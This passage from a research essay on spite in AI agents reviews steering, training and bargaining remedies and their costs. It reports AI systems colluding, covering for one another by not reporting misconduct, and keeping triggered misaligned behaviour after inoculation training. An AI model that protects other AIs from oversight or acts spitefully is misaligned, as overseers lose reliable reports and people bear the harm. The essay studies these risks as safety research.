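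Lee and colleagues propose steering that switches on only in certain contexts. They illustrate it with an agent that copies another's harmful language, but report no experiments. A developer could use the same idea to apply the AI-victim direction only when the counterpart is an AI, though the switch would fail if an AI counterpart passed for a person.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on who the victim is. The method finds the direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the other characters it can play, and keeps the model's activations within a fixed range along that direction. This makes the model more stable when users try to draw it into another role. The method would help if spite towards AIs came from a villainous character, but not if the default assistant were spiteful towards them.

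Behavioural tests are the most direct check because they don't depend on finding the right direction. The costly destruction game would work, with both human and AI counterparts. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the tests should also include situations that resemble the model's training, such as competing with other agents for a prize. Taylor recommends checking whether different measures of the same trait agree and whether they predict behaviour in new contexts, since researchers can't yet simulate the high-stakes conflicts that matter most. Taylor also warns that training a model directly on a test makes the test much less useful.

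Changes to training could prevent spite from developing. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on their absolute scores instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that training can penalise it. They are unsure whether such changes would last if a model later became misaligned, because its early motives might have no predictable effect on its final goals. But if those motives did influence its final goals, the effect could last, since agents tend to protect their preferences.

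Other training methods also have gaps. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning to make the change in behaviour more persistent. If the vector came only from cruelty to people, training could make the gap persistent too. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that training changes the model's general character less. The request is then dropped, but similar prompts can bring the behaviour back. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, repeating the original instruction still led to misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time. An instruction about competing with other agents would be a risky choice, because similar wording will appear in real use.

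The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes two attempts to reduce this problem. One replaces the prompt with a small add-on network that developers discard after training. This seems to leave fewer surprising triggers, but no version was best at both removing the bad trait and keeping the good ones. The other trains the model on clearly safe examples under varied ordinary prompts. This reduced leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data.

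Safe Pareto improvements, which the Center studies, can also reduce the damage from conflict without changing what agents want. They are changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, whatever their original strategies were. Very strong spite would limit this approach. If two agents both have $s$ above 1, any change that raises their combined payoff lowers their combined utility, so at least one of them will object.

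### What less spite could cost

A less spiteful agent may get worse deals. In the bargaining example, if a selfish counterpart made the only offer and knew how spiteful the agent was, it would offer the minimum the agent would accept, which is 40 points when $s = 0$ and about 47 when $s = 0.5$. Similarly, in repeated games, agents steered towards agreeableness did badly against less agreeable opponents.

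Macé and colleagues reply that the offer changes only if the counterpart knows the agent has become less spiteful. Often it won't know, or it will have fixed its bargaining policy beforehand. They also expect these interventions to matter most when alignment has failed, in which case a worse deal for the AI isn't necessarily a loss for people. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. The point about knowledge is less convincing if developers publish their interventions, because a capable counterpart could find out about them.

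Deterrence is a harder problem. An agent that never punishes anyone is easy to exploit, and Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. An agent without spite ($s = 0$) will still give up 1 point to punish if it expects to save more than 1 point later. But unlike a vengeful agent's threat, its threat loses credibility when no later interactions remain. A binding commitment to punish could solve this without a wish to harm.

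Researchers may find it hard to remove vengefulness while keeping deterrence. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people take revenge even in games where they won't meet the other player again, and that their talk of deterrence may be a rationalisation. Taylor proposes testing whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive.

The opposite risk is that AIs become too considerate of one another. With the prompt-based remedy for contagion, Llama's stated desire to cooperate with copies of itself rose by 11 points after the games, whereas without intervention it fell by 11. This could be useful in a negotiation but dangerous if one copy is supposed to report another's misconduct. If an agent gains 3 points by reporting and the other loses 10, reporting changes the agent's utility by $3 + 10s$. An indifferent agent ($s = 0$)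 therefore reports, but one with $s = -0.5$ stays silent.

A developer who brings $s$ down to zero removes spite without giving agents a new reason to protect one another, although they may still collude for profit, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did. But steering against a malicious direction might push $s$ past zero. If the direction contrasts cruelty with kindness, subtracting it also adds kindness, and steering too strongly could make a model unwilling to report another AI.
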